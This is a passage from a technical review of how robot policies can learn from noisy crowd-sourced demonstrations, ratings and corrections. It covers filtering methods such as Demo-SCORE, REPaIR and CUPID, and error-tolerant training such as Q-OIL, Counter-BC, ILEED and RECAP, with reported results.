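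These are large gains, but a simple success check would have rejected the same failed attempts. Lee and colleagues also told the filter to keep exactly as many demonstrations as there were true successes. A better test used 80 demonstrations of picking up a peach, a mango, a snack and some gum, with none marked as failures. QoQ chose the half that looked most useful for picking up a banana, and the policy then succeeded with the banana 93.3% of the time.

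The good set can also come from the policy itself. On a cabinet-opening task, Lee and colleagues ran a policy 20 times, with 5 successes and 15 failures. They scored each demonstration by its similarity to the successes minus its similarity to the failures. Training on the demonstrations filtered by this score produced a better policy than training on all the demonstrations.

### Learning to recognize success and failure

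Demo-SCORE makes a simpler use of rollouts. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, start from the observation that a person may be able to lift a spoon by its edge while a robot that copies this keeps dropping it. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations and run it at several points during training.
2. Train a small neural network to predict, from the robot's state at one moment, whether the rollout ended in success. Do this separately for each point in training except the last.
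3. Keep the network that makes the best predictions on the rollouts from the last point.
4. Apply it to every state in each demonstration and average the predicted chances of success. Discard the demonstration if its average is below the average for the rollouts that trained the network.

In a simulated square-nut task, Chen and colleagues mixed a skilled person's demonstrations with those of scripted controllers that used other grasps. Filtering the demonstrations with Demo-SCORE raised the average success rate from 79.9% to 94.4%. Keeping every demonstration and adding the policy's own successful rollouts gave 88.2%. Demo-SCORE still reached 92.0% with only ten rollouts to train each network.

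Success rose by 15 to 40 points on four tasks with a real robot. The filter mostly removed demonstrations that approached a strawberry from above or gripped a marker by the edge of its cap. These demonstrations had all succeeded when a person controlled the robot.

In a fifth task, the robot had to take a cup, fill it with jellybeans and deliver it. This task is especially relevant here because 124 of its 224 demonstrations came from a crowd. The other 100 came from experts, and Mirchandani and colleagues had collected both sets.

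| Step completed | All demonstrations | After Demo-SCORE |
|---|---|---|
| Took a cup | 70% | 96% |
| Put it down | 50% | 64% |
| Moved it under the dispenser | 10% | 44% |
| Filled it | 0% | 20% |
| Delivered it | 0% | 20% |

This is encouraging evidence that the approach works on a crowd's mistakes. But Chen and colleagues didn't report how a policy does when trained on only the 100 expert demonstrations. Keeping only the expert demonstrations is the easiest filter to try when a dataset has both expert and crowd demonstrations.

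Agia and colleagues object that Demo-SCORE can treat correlates of failure as causes. In the bookshelf task, rollouts mostly failed when a second book lay on top, so the network can learn to associate a stacked book with failure and may then discard the demonstrations that show how to deal with one. In the bin task, the method could not run because there were no successes to learn from.

The objection is sound, but the comparison put Demo-SCORE at a disadvantage. To stay within a limit of 25 rollouts, Agia and colleagues took them all from one point in training, so they could not run the check in step 3. When Chen and colleagues removed that check in simulation, the success rate fell from 94.4% to 88.5%.

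### Checking ratings against what the robot has learned

People can also teach a robot by rating its actions as good or bad. Two older methods filter these ratings as they arrive. One checks them against a reliable reward, while the other has only a small set of ratings that it assumes are right.

Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, introduced REPaIR in 2020. It assumes that the robot receives a correct but infrequent reward, such as 100 points for finishing a task. For every rated action in every state, it records M, the highest total reward of any attempt that included that action and rating. The trust in a positive rating is

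t = (M − lowest M) / (highest M − lowest M),

and the trust in a negative rating is 1 − t. REPaIR keeps a rating if the trust is above an upper threshold, reverses it if the trust is below a lower one, and ignores it otherwise.

For example, suppose the values of M range from −10 to 90 and an action's value is 85. Praise for the action has a trust of 0.95, and criticism has a trust of 0.05. With the thresholds of 0.05 and 0.35 that the team used in one simulation, REPaIR would keep the praise and turn the criticism into praise.

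Kessler Faulkner and colleagues simulated errors by making the ratings right only in a randomly chosen share of states. This makes the mistakes depend on the situation, like those of a person who doesn't know how far a robot's joints can bend. They added REPaIR to three learning methods, including the Policy Shaping approach behind Advise. When ratings were right in 40% of states, REPaIR beat all ten fixed levels of trust with two of the methods and eight of the ten with the third. When every rating was right, it did worse than at least half of the fixed levels with two of the methods, because it discarded good advice.

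A real arm then learned to grasp a cup, but its ratings came from an object detector that failed to detect the cup whenever the gripper blocked it. REPaIR averaged 1,788 over five runs, against 1,680 for the better of two fixed levels, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.44).

Li, Das and Taylor (2024), in *CANDERE-COACH*, removed the need for a reward. They train a classifier to predict whether the teacher will call an action good or bad, starting with a small set of correct ratings. In one of their tasks, balancing a pole on a cart, this took roughly 25 to 40. The filter then processes new ratings in batches:

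- The classifier calculates a loss for each rating. A rating that it considered 90% likely has a loss of 0.1, and one that it considered 10% likely has a loss of 2.3.
- The filter keeps the ratings with the lowest losses. If 30% of ratings are wrong, it keeps 70% of the batch.
- It reverses some of the ratings with the highest losses, on the reasoning that if "good" is wrong, "bad" must be right.
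- The policy and the classifier both learn from the kept and reversed ratings.

The ratings in the tests came from a scripted teacher, an expert policy, and the researchers reversed them at random with a fixed probability. With 30% of the ratings wrong, the method learned to balance the pole, open a locked door in a grid world and land a simulated spacecraft, and it beat the unfiltered versions on all three tasks. In one pole-balancing test, filtering raised the share of correct ratings to about 95%. With 40% wrong, the method still did best, but pole balancing became unstable and the average landing scored below the threshold for success.

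Random reversals are also the easiest kind of error to filter. Li and colleagues found that, given unlimited ratings, even the unfiltered learner could eventually balance the pole with 40% of them wrong, because random errors average out. A person who misunderstands the task, however, makes the same mistake in every similar situation. The classifier could learn that mistake as a pattern, and the ratings that repeat it would then have low losses. The method also needs to know the error rate in advance. It can tolerate 10% or 20% errors in its initial ratings, but results began to worsen at 30%. Li and colleagues left tests with human teachers and other kinds of error for future work.

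Both methods can also reject a correct rating because it contradicts something the robot has learned wrongly. REPaIR places little trust in praise for the right action until an attempt that includes the action goes well. In CANDERE-COACH, the classifier trains on the ratings it has reversed, so an early mistake can reinforce itself. This may have happened in the landing task, where a version that filtered ratings without reversing any did worse than using no filter. Li and colleagues blame the result on noise that had reached the classifier.

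Hosseini and colleagues' trust values don't require a known error rate or a clean starting set, but they also go wrong when most contributors give reversed answers. For all of these methods, there must be some reason to think the learner is right more often than wrong before it starts overruling people.

### Computing, robot time and the situations tried

Agia and colleagues say that calculating CUPID's scores takes about as much computation as training the policy. In Xu and colleagues' version, each scoring policy took about 12 hours on one graphics processor. The computation required rises steeply with the size of the policy and the dataset. A different team, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), estimated in *ATHENA* that a CUPID-style calculation for a billion-parameter policy and 50 simulated tasks would take about 8,055 processor-hours. They reduced this to 26 processor-hours by compressing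 the gradients within each layer and approximating H more coarsely.

On six real tasks, the method kept two-thirds of 720 demonstrations. The policy trained on them succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 60% for a policy trained on all the data and 50% for one trained on a random two-thirds. With 150 trials per policy, the 8-point difference could be due to chance, but the 18-point difference is probably real.

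Computing is therefore becoming a smaller obstacle than robot time. CUPID used 25 rollouts for each real task, and Demo-SCORE used 100 to 125. At two minutes per attempt, 125 attempts occupy a robot for just over four hours. Both teams argue that researchers already run their policies to evaluate them and can reuse those rollouts. This holds for the first policy, but the policy trained on the filtered data needs a new evaluation. Agia and colleagues also found that data chosen with a small policy improved a much larger pretrained policy, so a team may not need its largest model to score demonstrations.

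The need for a partly competent policy is harder to avoid. Demo-SCORE needs some successful rollouts, and because the first policy never completed the jellybean task, Chen and colleagues had to give credit for individual steps. They add that a policy may never attempt some of the strategies people demonstrated, in which case its rollouts contain no evidence about those strategies.

The scores also apply only to the situations in which the policy ran. In the bin experiment, the researchers ran the rollouts after shifting the weight. If they had used the original bin, sliding would presumably have worked, and CUPID would have been unlikely to remove the sliding demonstrations. A demonstration of a rare recovery could likewise get a score near zero if the policy never had to make that recovery during the rollouts. Chen and colleagues accept that their filter may narrow the range of states a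 policy can handle, and recommend it for the final stage of training on a particular task rather than for broad pretraining.

One response is to keep collecting evidence after deployment. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents CUPID partly as a way to trace a deployed robot's failures to the demonstrations that contributed to them. *TUCO* (2026) uses successful attempts already recorded on real robots to choose among simulated demonstrations. This avoids new rollouts but leaves out evidence from failures.

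*Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation* (November 2026) criticizes CUPID, QoQ and Demo-SCORE for having to train or run a policy before they can filter anything. Its method passes the candidate demonstrations and a set of target examples through an existing policy, without further training. This should save a good deal of time, but someone still has to choose the target examples. The filter can't account for situations missing from those examples, just as a filter that relies on rollouts can't account for situations that no rollout reached.

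## Keeping noisy contributions and learning around the errors

A rejected demonstration usually contains something useful. Someone who fumbles a grasp may recover and finish the task, and a policy trained without recoveries has no example to follow when it fumbles. *How to Better Train VLAs* (2026), which draws lessons from a robot-learning competition, describes a trade-off in which keeping the whole recording teaches the policy the mistake as well as the recovery, while discarding it loses both.

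The alternative is to keep the noisy data and change the training so that errors do less damage. The learning algorithm can use people's feedback only to guide where the robot explores, train on noisy data first and expert data last, correct doubtful actions, or give those actions less weight.

### Feedback that only steers exploration

In reinforcement learning, a reward both defines the best behavior and helps the robot find it. Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, used human feedback only for the second purpose. Their method, HuGE (Human Guided Exploration), applies to tasks that end in a recognizable state, such as a finished stack of blocks. It repeats four steps:

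1. People look at two states the robot has reached and choose the one closer to the goal.
2. A neural network learns an estimated distance d from these choices, by assuming that people pick state 1 with probability exp(−d₁) / [exp(−d₁) + exp(−d₂)].
3. The robot chooses a state to return to, with probability proportional to exp(−αd), and acts randomly once it gets there.
4. The policy learns from the recordings by hindsight relabeling, which treats whatever state the robot reached as if it had been the goal.

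If the robot tries to push a block to the right and it slides left, the recording is still a correct example of how to move a block left. The policy learns to imitate these recordings without using people's comparisons, so a wrong comparison can send the robot to an unpromising place but can't make the policy imitate a wrong action.

It can waste a lot of time, though. Suppose the robot has reached three states with estimated distances of 1, 2 and 4, and bad comparisons have assigned the 4 to the most promising state. The robot still returns to that state about once in 28 attempts if α is 1, but only about once in 8,500 if α is 3. α therefore controls how much the robot relies on the crowd's feedback, and a low value makes learning slower but safer.

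Torne and colleagues added large amounts of noise to simulated comparisons and found that learning took longer but still reached the same result. The more common approach of using the comparisons as a reward worked less well. They then asked 109 non-experts in 13 countries on three continents to help with a simulated kitchen task. They suggested that each person make 30 comparisons, which took less than two minutes, and collected 2,678 in total. The robot learned better from these than from simulated comparisons, probably because a crude rule generated the simulated ones.

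HuGE saves human time by using more robot time. On a real arm, learning to pick up and place an object took 20 hours and about 130 comparisons, even though the policy started from five demonstrations. The method also can't learn that a route is unacceptable, because hindsight relabeling counts any route to the goal as a good example.

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to people's corrections after measuring how good those corrections were. Eight people who already knew how to steer a robot supervised three simulated tasks and took over when they saw fit. The researchers scored each action by estimating how many steps remained to the goal after it and dividing by the number that would remain after the best action. A score of 2 means the action leaves the robot twice as many steps from the goal as the best action would.

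Corrections averaged 3.16, compared with 1.91 for ordinary demonstrations. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than when the person stepped in. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of cases, depending on the participant. Some of the gap between corrections and demonstrations may arise because people take over when the robot is already in trouble. But the participants were experienced, so crowd workers could well do worse.

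Q-OIL therefore rewards the robot for trying what people did without assuming they were right. It adds a small bonus b to the reward whenever a person is in control. But reinforcement learning passes rewards backward to the actions that led to them. With a bonus of 0.2 and a discount of 0.99 per step, the action just before a takeover would gain 0.198 and the action ten steps before it 0.18. The robot would learn that getting stuck earns it a bonus, because a person then takes over.

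To prevent this, Q-OIL trains two critics, which are networks that estimate the future reward of an action. Their targets are

task critic: r + γQ_task(s′, a′)

optimistic critic: r + b + γQ_task(s′, a′),

where r is the task reward, γ is the discount, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The policy follows the optimistic critic, but both critics take their estimate of the future from the task critic, which never receives the bonus. The bonus therefore stays with the person's own actions. It also matters less as the robot improves and people step in less often.

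Q-OIL separates guidance from target less completely than HuGE does, because it also trains the policy to imitate the corrections directly, with a fixed weight of about 0.1. A consistently wrong correction could still have a small effect on the final behavior.

Four people tested six methods on two simulated tasks, and Q-OIL did best on both. Teegavarapu and colleagues then used it to improve pretrained policies for a two-armed robot. With Q-OIL, the robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 attempts, while a method that combined reinforcement learning with plain imitation of the corrections never completed the task. When pouring coffee beans from a test tube, the robot succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts with Q-OIL and 3 of 10 with the other method. Q-OIL also needed less human control during training.

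Q-OIL's advantage depends on corrections being poor. In simulations with perfect corrections, methods that simply imitate them were competitive, and Q-OIL's lead appeared as the corrections got worse.

### Crowd data first, expert data last

Another approach is to include the crowd's demonstrations early in training and then train on expert demonstrations alone. The later training should correct bad habits wherever the experts showed something better, while the policy may keep what it learned about situations that only the crowd encountered.

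The RoboCrowd project tested this with demonstrations collected on its robot in a university café. Over two weeks, 231 people recorded 817 episodes in which they steered two arms to pick up candy, open a bag or dispense jelly beans. They spent 36% of the time just playing. Mirchandani and colleagues rated every moment of the recordings from 0 for play to 3 for the best task data, mainly by how smooth the motion was and whether the person had to retry.

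They then trained policies on expert demonstrations alone, on a mixture of expert and crowd data, and on the mixture followed by expert data. Each result below comes from 40 trials. Results for the first four tasks are success rates, and those for the last two are scores out of 100 that give partial credit.

| Task | Expert only | Mixed | Mixed, then expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a Hi-Chew | 37.5 | 27.5 | 42.5 |
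| Pick up a Tootsie Roll | 42.5 | 25.0 | 40.0 |
| Pick up a Hershey's Kiss | 20.0 | 32.5 | 35.0 |
| Pick up a Hi-Chew, second scene | 20.0 | 12.5 | 40.0 |
| Dispense a jelly bean | 48.9 | 8.9 | 19.7 |
| Take a candy from a closed bag | 5.4 | 17.1 | 22.1 |

On the four picking tasks, the average success rate was 30% with expert data, 24% with the mixture and 39% with the two-stage method. The last two methods used the same demonstrations, so the order of training matters. The largest gain over expert data was 20 percentage points, from 8 successes to 16, which is borderline significant on its own. Crowd data also helped with a task that the crowd had never attempted. After early training on the candy bag, a policy trained on 50 expert demonstrations of unzipping a bag of tools succeeded 80% of the time, up from 60%.

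On the jelly-bean task, by contrast, adding crowd data in either form made the policy much worse, which Mirchandani and colleagues attribute to the unusual diversity of those demonstrations. Demo-SCORE later improved results on the same task by filtering the mixture, but the earlier scores suggest that leaving out the crowd data altogether might have worked too.

The policies used task data of any rating, so it is unclear whether removing the low-rated moments before the first stage would have helped further or made the jelly-bean policy work.

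### Looking for the action the person meant

An imperfect action may be close to a good one. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025) assumes that a person's demonstrations all express one consistent policy, with errors added. Its method, Counter-BC, lets the learning algorithm replace actions with nearby ones that fit the rest of the data better, instead of deciding whether to keep each original action.

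For an action a in state s, let C(s, a) be the set of actions within a radius Δ of a. The policy π minimizes

L = −Σ₍s,a₎ Σ_{a′ in C(s,a)} π̂(a′ | s) log π(a′ | s),

where π̂ is the policy's own distribution restricted to C(s, a) and rescaled to add up to one. Ordinary behavior cloning is the special case in which Δ is zero and the only action in the set is the one the person took.

Suppose someone pushes a box at 12 cm/s, but similar demonstrations have trained the policy to favor 10 cm/s. The policy currently assigns probabilities of 60% to 10 cm/s, 30% to 12 cm/s and 10% to 20 cm/s. With a radius of 2 cm/s, the set contains 10 and 12, and the loss is 0.74. If the probability of 10 cm/s rises to 90% and the other two fall to 5% each, the loss falls to 0.26. The same change would raise the behavior cloning loss from 1.20 to 3.00.

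The loss is low when the policy concentrates on a single action within the radius. This works if the rest of the data indicates what the person meant. However, the actions the policy already favors also help determine which action is treated as correct, so a shared mistake could reinforce itself.

Sagheb and Losey tested Counter-BC with 20 people who each steered a robot arm to play air hockey for two minutes. Their demonstrations included missed and off-center shots. In 50 tests per method, Counter-BC hit the puck significantly more often than behavior cloning and two methods that give less weight to doubtful actions. One of those two was at a disadvantage because it normally uses each demonstrator's identity, which the experiment did not record.

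The other, which favors the most common actions, sometimes beat Counter-BC in simulations where people acted correctly most of the time and randomly otherwise. The most common action is then the right one, so considering nearby actions helps little.

Choosing the radius is the main practical problem. If it is too large, almost any consistent behavior gives a low loss, and Sagheb and Losey found that the policy can then perform worse than one trained with plain behavior cloning. They recommend starting with a small radius and increasing it gradually, which requires some way to test the policy. The method also handles errors in control better than misunderstandings of the task. If a person fetches the wrong ingredient with perfect control, the right action is probably nowhere near the one they showed.

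### Weighting people and actions

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, extended the idea behind Dawid and Skene's method to demonstrations. Their method, ILEED, learns a policy and each person's skill together, without an answer key. The expertise of person i in state s is

ρ = σ(f(s) · ωᵢ),

where f(s) is a list of numbers describing the skills that the state requires, ωᵢ describes how good the person is at each of them, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. When there are |A| possible actions, ILEED assumes that the person takes action a with probability

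ρπ(a | s) + (1 − ρ)/|A|.

An expert follows the ideal policy π, and someone with no expertise acts at random. Training adjusts π, f and ω to make the recorded actions as likely as possible.

For example, suppose the policy gives one of four possible actions a probability of 10%. If a person with expertise of 0.9 takes that action, raising the policy's probability to 20% makes the recorded action 78% more likely. If the person's expertise is 0.2, the same increase makes it only 9% more likely. The expert's action therefore has much more influence on the policy, but the novice's still has some.

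In one simulated navigation task, nine of ten demonstrators acted almost entirely at random. ILEED earned an average reward of 0.91, while behavior cloning earned 0.18. This shows that a majority of bad demonstrators need not ruin the result, but only when the bad demonstrators don't make the same errors. Behavior cloning was also a weak baseline on this task, reaching just 0.63 when all ten demonstrators were good.

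The test with real people used robomimic's square-nut task, for which six operators gave 50 demonstrations each. The dataset's creators had classed two operators as better, two as average and two as worse. Beliaev and colleagues trained on every combination of these groups.

| Operators included | Demonstrations | Behavior cloning | ILEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 100 | 39.3% | 46.7% |
| Average | 100 | 45.3% | 53.3% |
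| Better | 100 | 66.0% | 72.7% |
| Worse and average | 200 | 55.3% | 59.3% |
| Worse and better | 200 | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Average and better | 200 | 74.0% | 77.3% |
| All | 300 | 78.0% | 78.0% |

ILEED helped most when there was little data and made no difference with all 300 demonstrations. This is odd, because the full dataset also had the widest range of skill. Each result comes from three training runs, so some of the smaller differences could be chance. In this experiment, ILEED gave each person a single expertise value, because letting the value vary by state did not improve the results.

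A person's average skill is a rough guide to any particular action. RECAP instead labels short stretches of behavior by whether they brought the robot closer to success. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, built it for vision-language-action models, which are large policies that take camera images and a written instruction. A value network V learns to predict the negative of the number of steps remaining, with a large penalty for failure. The advantage of the next N steps is

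A = V(after) − V(before) − N.

If the robot goes from 40 steps remaining to 25 in ten steps, A is −25 + 40 − 10 = +5, so it made faster progress than expected. If it fumbles and still has 38 steps remaining, A is −8. RECAP compares A with a threshold for the task and adds the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the policy's input. Training minimizes

−log π(a | o, ℓ) − α log π(a | I, o, ℓ),

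where o is the observation, ℓ the instruction, I the label, and α the weight of the second term. The policy learns from good and bad actions alike, but it also learns which label goes with which. When it runs, the system gives it the positive label. A fumble can therefore teach the policy about objects and movement without becoming something it tries to do.

With this method, Amin and colleagues more than doubled the number of tasks their robots completed successfully per hour when making espresso and folding varied laundry, and cut failures by about half. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight. These gains include the benefit of letting the robots practice, so they don't measure the labels' contribution alone.

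RECAP uses a value network to label the robot's own actions, but it labels every human correction as positive, whatever the network estimates. Amin and colleagues justify this by assuming that experts always correct well, though they admit that even experts can't guarantee consistent corrections. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which adapts RECAP to a humanoid robot for shops, keeps the same rule. Teegavarapu and colleagues' measurements make the assumption look doubtful even for experienced operators, and it would be risky with a crowd. A simple change would be to have the value network label corrections too, although it may be unreliable in the rare situations where people step in.

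*Learning from Failure* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of reducing the influence of bad actions, labeling and weighting, on five real tasks. The policies learned from demonstrations and the robot's own attempts, without human corrections. Weighting each action by its advantage gave 45 successes in 75 trials and RECAP's labels gave 46, so the choice of method evidently mattered little on these tasks.

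Repairing the actions mattered much more. The method, DGAC, finds a similar moment in a successful attempt and uses it to generate several alternatives to the failed action. One network predicts what each alternative would lead to, and another chooses the most promising result. Policies trained with these repairs succeeded in 64 of 75 trials, compared with 47 when the same recordings had only labels. When DGAC chose among the alternatives at random, the figure fell to 39, so poorly chosen repairs were worse than none. DGAC worked best on small errors, where the robot had similar successes to draw on. The errors in these trials were a robot's, and nobody seems to have tried the method on errors made by a crowd of people.

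### Removing data compared with keeping it

A filtered set can be compared with a random subset of the same number of demonstrations or with everything people recorded. The second comparison holds human effort equal, because the rejected demonstrations also took time to record. Many filters do better than the random subset but worse than keeping everything.

| Test | Source | Filtered | Random subset of the same size | Everything |
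|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square nut, shortest half | CuraEval | 76.5% | 70.7% | 79.7% |
| Square nut, two better operators | Beliaev and colleagues | 66.0% | – | 78.0% |
| Pushing a block, smoothest half by TED | RINSE | 88% | 59% | 68% |
| Six real tasks, best two-thirds | ATHENA | 68% | 50% | 60% |
| Opening a microwave, best 60% | Sojib and colleagues | 38% | – | 15% |

On the square-nut task, demonstration quality matters a great deal when the number of demonstrations is fixed. A policy trained on 100 demonstrations from the better operators succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 39% for a policy trained on the same number from the worse operators. But adding the worse operators' demonstrations to the better operators' raised success to 73%, almost as much as adding the average operators' did. Rejecting the two worst operators outright would therefore have removed a useful third of the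 data.

Paying the better operators for another 100 demonstrations might have helped more than paying the worse ones, but the dataset doesn't contain those extra demonstrations. Once a team has paid for mediocre demonstrations, keeping them can be right even if it would not pay for them again.

The three real-robot tests favor removing noisy demonstrations. The clearest case is the microwave task, where each person's few demonstrations were used only to fine-tune a general-purpose policy. The policy already knew how to move an arm and only had to learn how to open this microwave, and a few confused recordings made up a large share of the examples. The square-nut policies, however, had to learn everything from the demonstrations, so even awkward ones could teach them something about reaching and grasping.

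This suggests keeping more data early in training and filtering more strictly during final tuning. RoboCrowd's picking tasks fit that advice, and Demo-SCORE recommends using its filter in the last stage. RECAP similarly learns from good and bad behavior in tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then treats every demonstration of the target task as good. Amin and colleagues found that this worked slightly better than estimating labels at that stage, which makes sense only if those demonstrations are already fairly clean.

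The crowd data in the jelly-bean result did harm even when expert data came last, so noisy data isn't always safe to use in early training. Strict filtering during final tuning can also remove variety the robot needs, as an agreement filter would have done in CUPID's bin task.

Small datasets make the choice harder because each recording matters more, whether it contains a mistake or the only example of a recovery. *How to Better Train VLAs* therefore recommends judging segments rather than whole recordings. In the competition, one team removed unusually long and short recordings, while another used motion statistics to find rare but important behavior. Removing long recordings risks discarding such behavior, since recordings that contain a recovery are often long.

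Removing parts of recordings can leave too little data from some stages of a task, as Lee and colleagues found when they selected individual actions. A segment filter may therefore need to keep a minimum amount from each stage. Labels like RECAP's avoid this problem by marking a fumble as negative and the recovery as positive within the same recording, so no data has to be discarded. However, these labels require a value network that can distinguish a fumble from a recovery, and a few dozen demonstrations of a new task may be too few to train one.

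## When disagreement is an error and when it is another valid action

Every method that compares people's answers, whether by voting or by estimating their expertise, needs a way to treat cases where two people do different things. Agreement filters assume that at least one of them is wrong, which is true only if the situation has a single right answer. Robot tasks often have several. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) points out that a robot can approach from different sides. It can often also vary when it closes its gripper, or which object it takes if more than one fits the instruction.

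### Five people and one obstacle

Suppose a box 20 cm wide stands in a robot's path and five people each steer the robot safely around it. Three of their routes pass 18, 20 and 22 cm to the left of the box's center, and two pass 19 and 21 cm to the right.

The average route is 4 cm left of the center, which goes into the box. A policy trained to minimize squared error learns this average route. In a toy example in *GE-Act 2.0*, a network trained this way on actions near −1 and +1 predicts zero.

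Voting avoids the collision by choosing left, but it discards two valid answers. These may be the only examples of the route the robot will need when something blocks the left side.

Voting also gives a misleading measure of people's reliability. Suppose people repeatedly face similar choices between left and right, and most of them go left 60% of the time. In groups of five, someone who always goes left matches the majority 82% of the time, while someone who always goes right matches it 52% of the time. If a system treats these figures as reliabilities, the log-odds weights are 1.52 and 0.10. The first person's vote then counts about fifteen times as much as the second's, though neither has made a mistake.

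*Crowdsourcing Controller* (2022) avoids this penalty in a system that lets a group control a video game. Players normally gain reliability points when they agree with the majority and lose them when they disagree, but their scores stay the same when every input was viable. This works if the viable inputs are already known, but in an unfamiliar kitchen the filter is supposed to identify them.

Clustering keeps both routes, but it needs a rule for small groups. If a cable lay on the floor to the right of the box, out of the camera's view, the two people who went right would have made the same mistake, but the recordings would look the same. A filter that requires two people per group would keep the right-hand route with or without the cable, and one that requires three would reject it either way.

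If people err independently, two people choosing the same action is some evidence that the action is valid, because they would rarely make the same mistake by chance. But if a hidden cable causes both mistakes, their choices will match every time.

In *Good in Bad (GiB)*, Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues (2026) tested whether a filter could do better than counting. They collected 60 demonstrations of a robot moving a pot: 20 using the left handle, 20 using the right handle, and 20 with errors. Because the groups were the same size, a filter could not identify the errors by counting. Yet BED, an earlier detector that looks for demonstrations a policy has trouble imitating, identified all the erroneous ones and kept demonstrations of both handles. DemInf also found all the errors.

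According to the BED paper, the method learns a numerical description of the demonstrations that places those using either handle close together and the errors apart from them. Other representations also separated the two handle groups from each other, which would make a valid group look like another kind of error.

This result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because two-thirds of the demonstrations were valid, and those were split evenly between the handles. A filter might still reject valid but rare actions, such as three right-handed grasps among forty left-handed ones.

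The new method, GiB, adds a second stage that fits a single bell-shaped distribution to each part of the task and rejects the parts farthest from its center. If half the grasps were at one handle, at −1, and half at the other, at +1, the center would be at zero, and a grasp in the empty space between the handles would score better than either valid grasp. The method therefore depends on the first stage to bring grasps of the two handles close together.

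Even when a filter keeps every valid way to do a task, the policy may not learn them all. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) describes a task in which a two-armed robot rotates a QR code. The robot can use either arm and turn the code in either direction, and each of the four combinations made up 23% to 27% of the demonstrations. A standard diffusion policy used one combination 58% of the time, another 36%, and the other two 7% and 0%. It still succeeded in 87% of attempts, so a policy can have a high success rate without learning every valid option.

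### When the robot and the person choose differently

A similar problem arises when a system compares the robot's planned action with a person's. In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) studied policies trained in simulators that leave out something important. For example, a driving policy may never have encountered an ambulance. If it can't tell a road with an ambulance from one without, it will keep driving when it should pull over. They call a state a blind spot if the policy's action would be unacceptable in at least one real situation that looks the same to the policy. They tried to predict these states so that the robot could ask for help.

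A system can look for a policy's blind spots by comparing each action in a demonstration with what the policy would have done, and marking a possible blind spot wherever the two differ. But both actions may be acceptable, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues call the resulting false alarms "action mismatch" noise. If the policy would have passed the box on the right, three of the five people above would trigger a false alarm, so a majority vote would wrongly mark a blind spot.

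Corrections avoid this noise because the person watches the policy act and interrupts only when an action is unacceptable. None of the five people would need to interrupt a safe pass on the right. The system then treats their silence as approval, which is reasonable only if they are paying attention.

Both kinds of feedback can still give conflicting labels for the same state. If there is an ambulance on one road in twenty, the policy's usual action may receive 19 "acceptable" labels and one "unacceptable" label for what looks like the same road. A majority vote would label that state safe. With corrections, however, a single "unacceptable" label proves that the state is a blind spot, and even a state with only "acceptable" labels could be one.

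Ramakrishnan and colleagues combined the labels using Dawid and Skene's method, estimating how common blind spots were and how often safe and unsafe states produced each label. For feedback without mismatch noise, they set the probability of a false alarm to zero. They then trained a classifier on the combined labels to predict blind spots in states the feedback had not covered.

The tests used two simple video games and a simulated supervisor that was either strict, accepting only the best action, or lenient, also accepting actions that were not much worse. Leniency makes more actions valid, which increases mismatch noise. The table gives results for states that the feedback covered in the fruit-catching game. The F1 score combines the share of flagged states that were blind spots with the share of blind spots that were flagged, and a perfect score is 1.

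| Feedback | F1, strict supervisor | F1, lenient supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Random states, policy's action judged directly | 0.996 | 0.825 |
| Random states, actions compared | 0.997 | 0.837 |
| Demonstrations, actions compared | 0.487 | 0.209 |
| Demonstrations, mismatches then reviewed | 0.476 | 0.084 |
| Corrections | 0.478 | 0.636 |

When the states were random, Dawid and Skene's method handled mismatch noise so well that comparing actions was as good as judging them directly. It also did much better than majority vote, which labeled most states safe. With demonstrations from a lenient supervisor, though, it did no better than majority vote.

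Demonstrations did badly mainly because a skilled player stays away from dangerous fruit, so they contained little information about what to do near it. The policy went right up to the fruit, and the corrections were made there. Mismatch noise was a smaller problem. Having the supervisor judge whether each mismatched action was acceptable removed the noise, but the score fell further.

In the second game, a bird flies between pipes. With the lenient supervisor, a policy that never asked for help scored −316 on average. When it used blind spots learned from corrections, it asked for help 14% of the time and scored −125. With blind spots learned from demonstrations, it asked 23% of the time and scored −186. With the strict supervisor, an action that differed from the supervisor's usually was a mistake, and the gap was smaller. The policy scored −147 with corrections and −198 with demonstrations.

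No people took part in these tests, and the simulated supervisor never lost concentration. Teegavarapu and colleagues later found that experienced operators left the robot further from its goal in 30% of takeovers. A human correction is therefore better evidence that the person objected to the robot's action than that their replacement action was right.

### Collecting several valid actions on purpose

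When more than one answer can be right, a team can deliberately ask for different ones. In *CrowdMAPS*, Song, Chandirasekar and colleagues (2026) did this for five real tasks: putting a cube in a drawer, inserting a pole into a hole, pouring nails from a cup, sorting cubes by color and pressing lights.

An expert first recorded ordinary demonstrations. The system then showed 47 people the moments when the robot had to choose its next target, on a web page with camera views and a 3D reconstruction of the scene. Each person moved a virtual gripper to another pose that would advance the task. Most of them (79%) had never used a robot arm. On the four tasks with timing data, a typical answer took 7 to 12 seconds.

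A researcher checked each answer and accepted it only if it followed the original demonstration's strategy, matched the instruction, and was safe and physically coherent. The acceptance rate was 51% for the drawer, 66% for pouring, 83% for sorting, 94% for the lights and 98% for insertion. The researcher also rejected valid actions that followed a different strategy, so these rates don't measure accuracy.

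There was good reason to reject crowd actions that belonged to an entirely different strategy. The robot never carried out the crowd's actions, so the data doesn't contain the states they would have led to. A policy that learned such a strategy could choose the first step but would have no example of the second.

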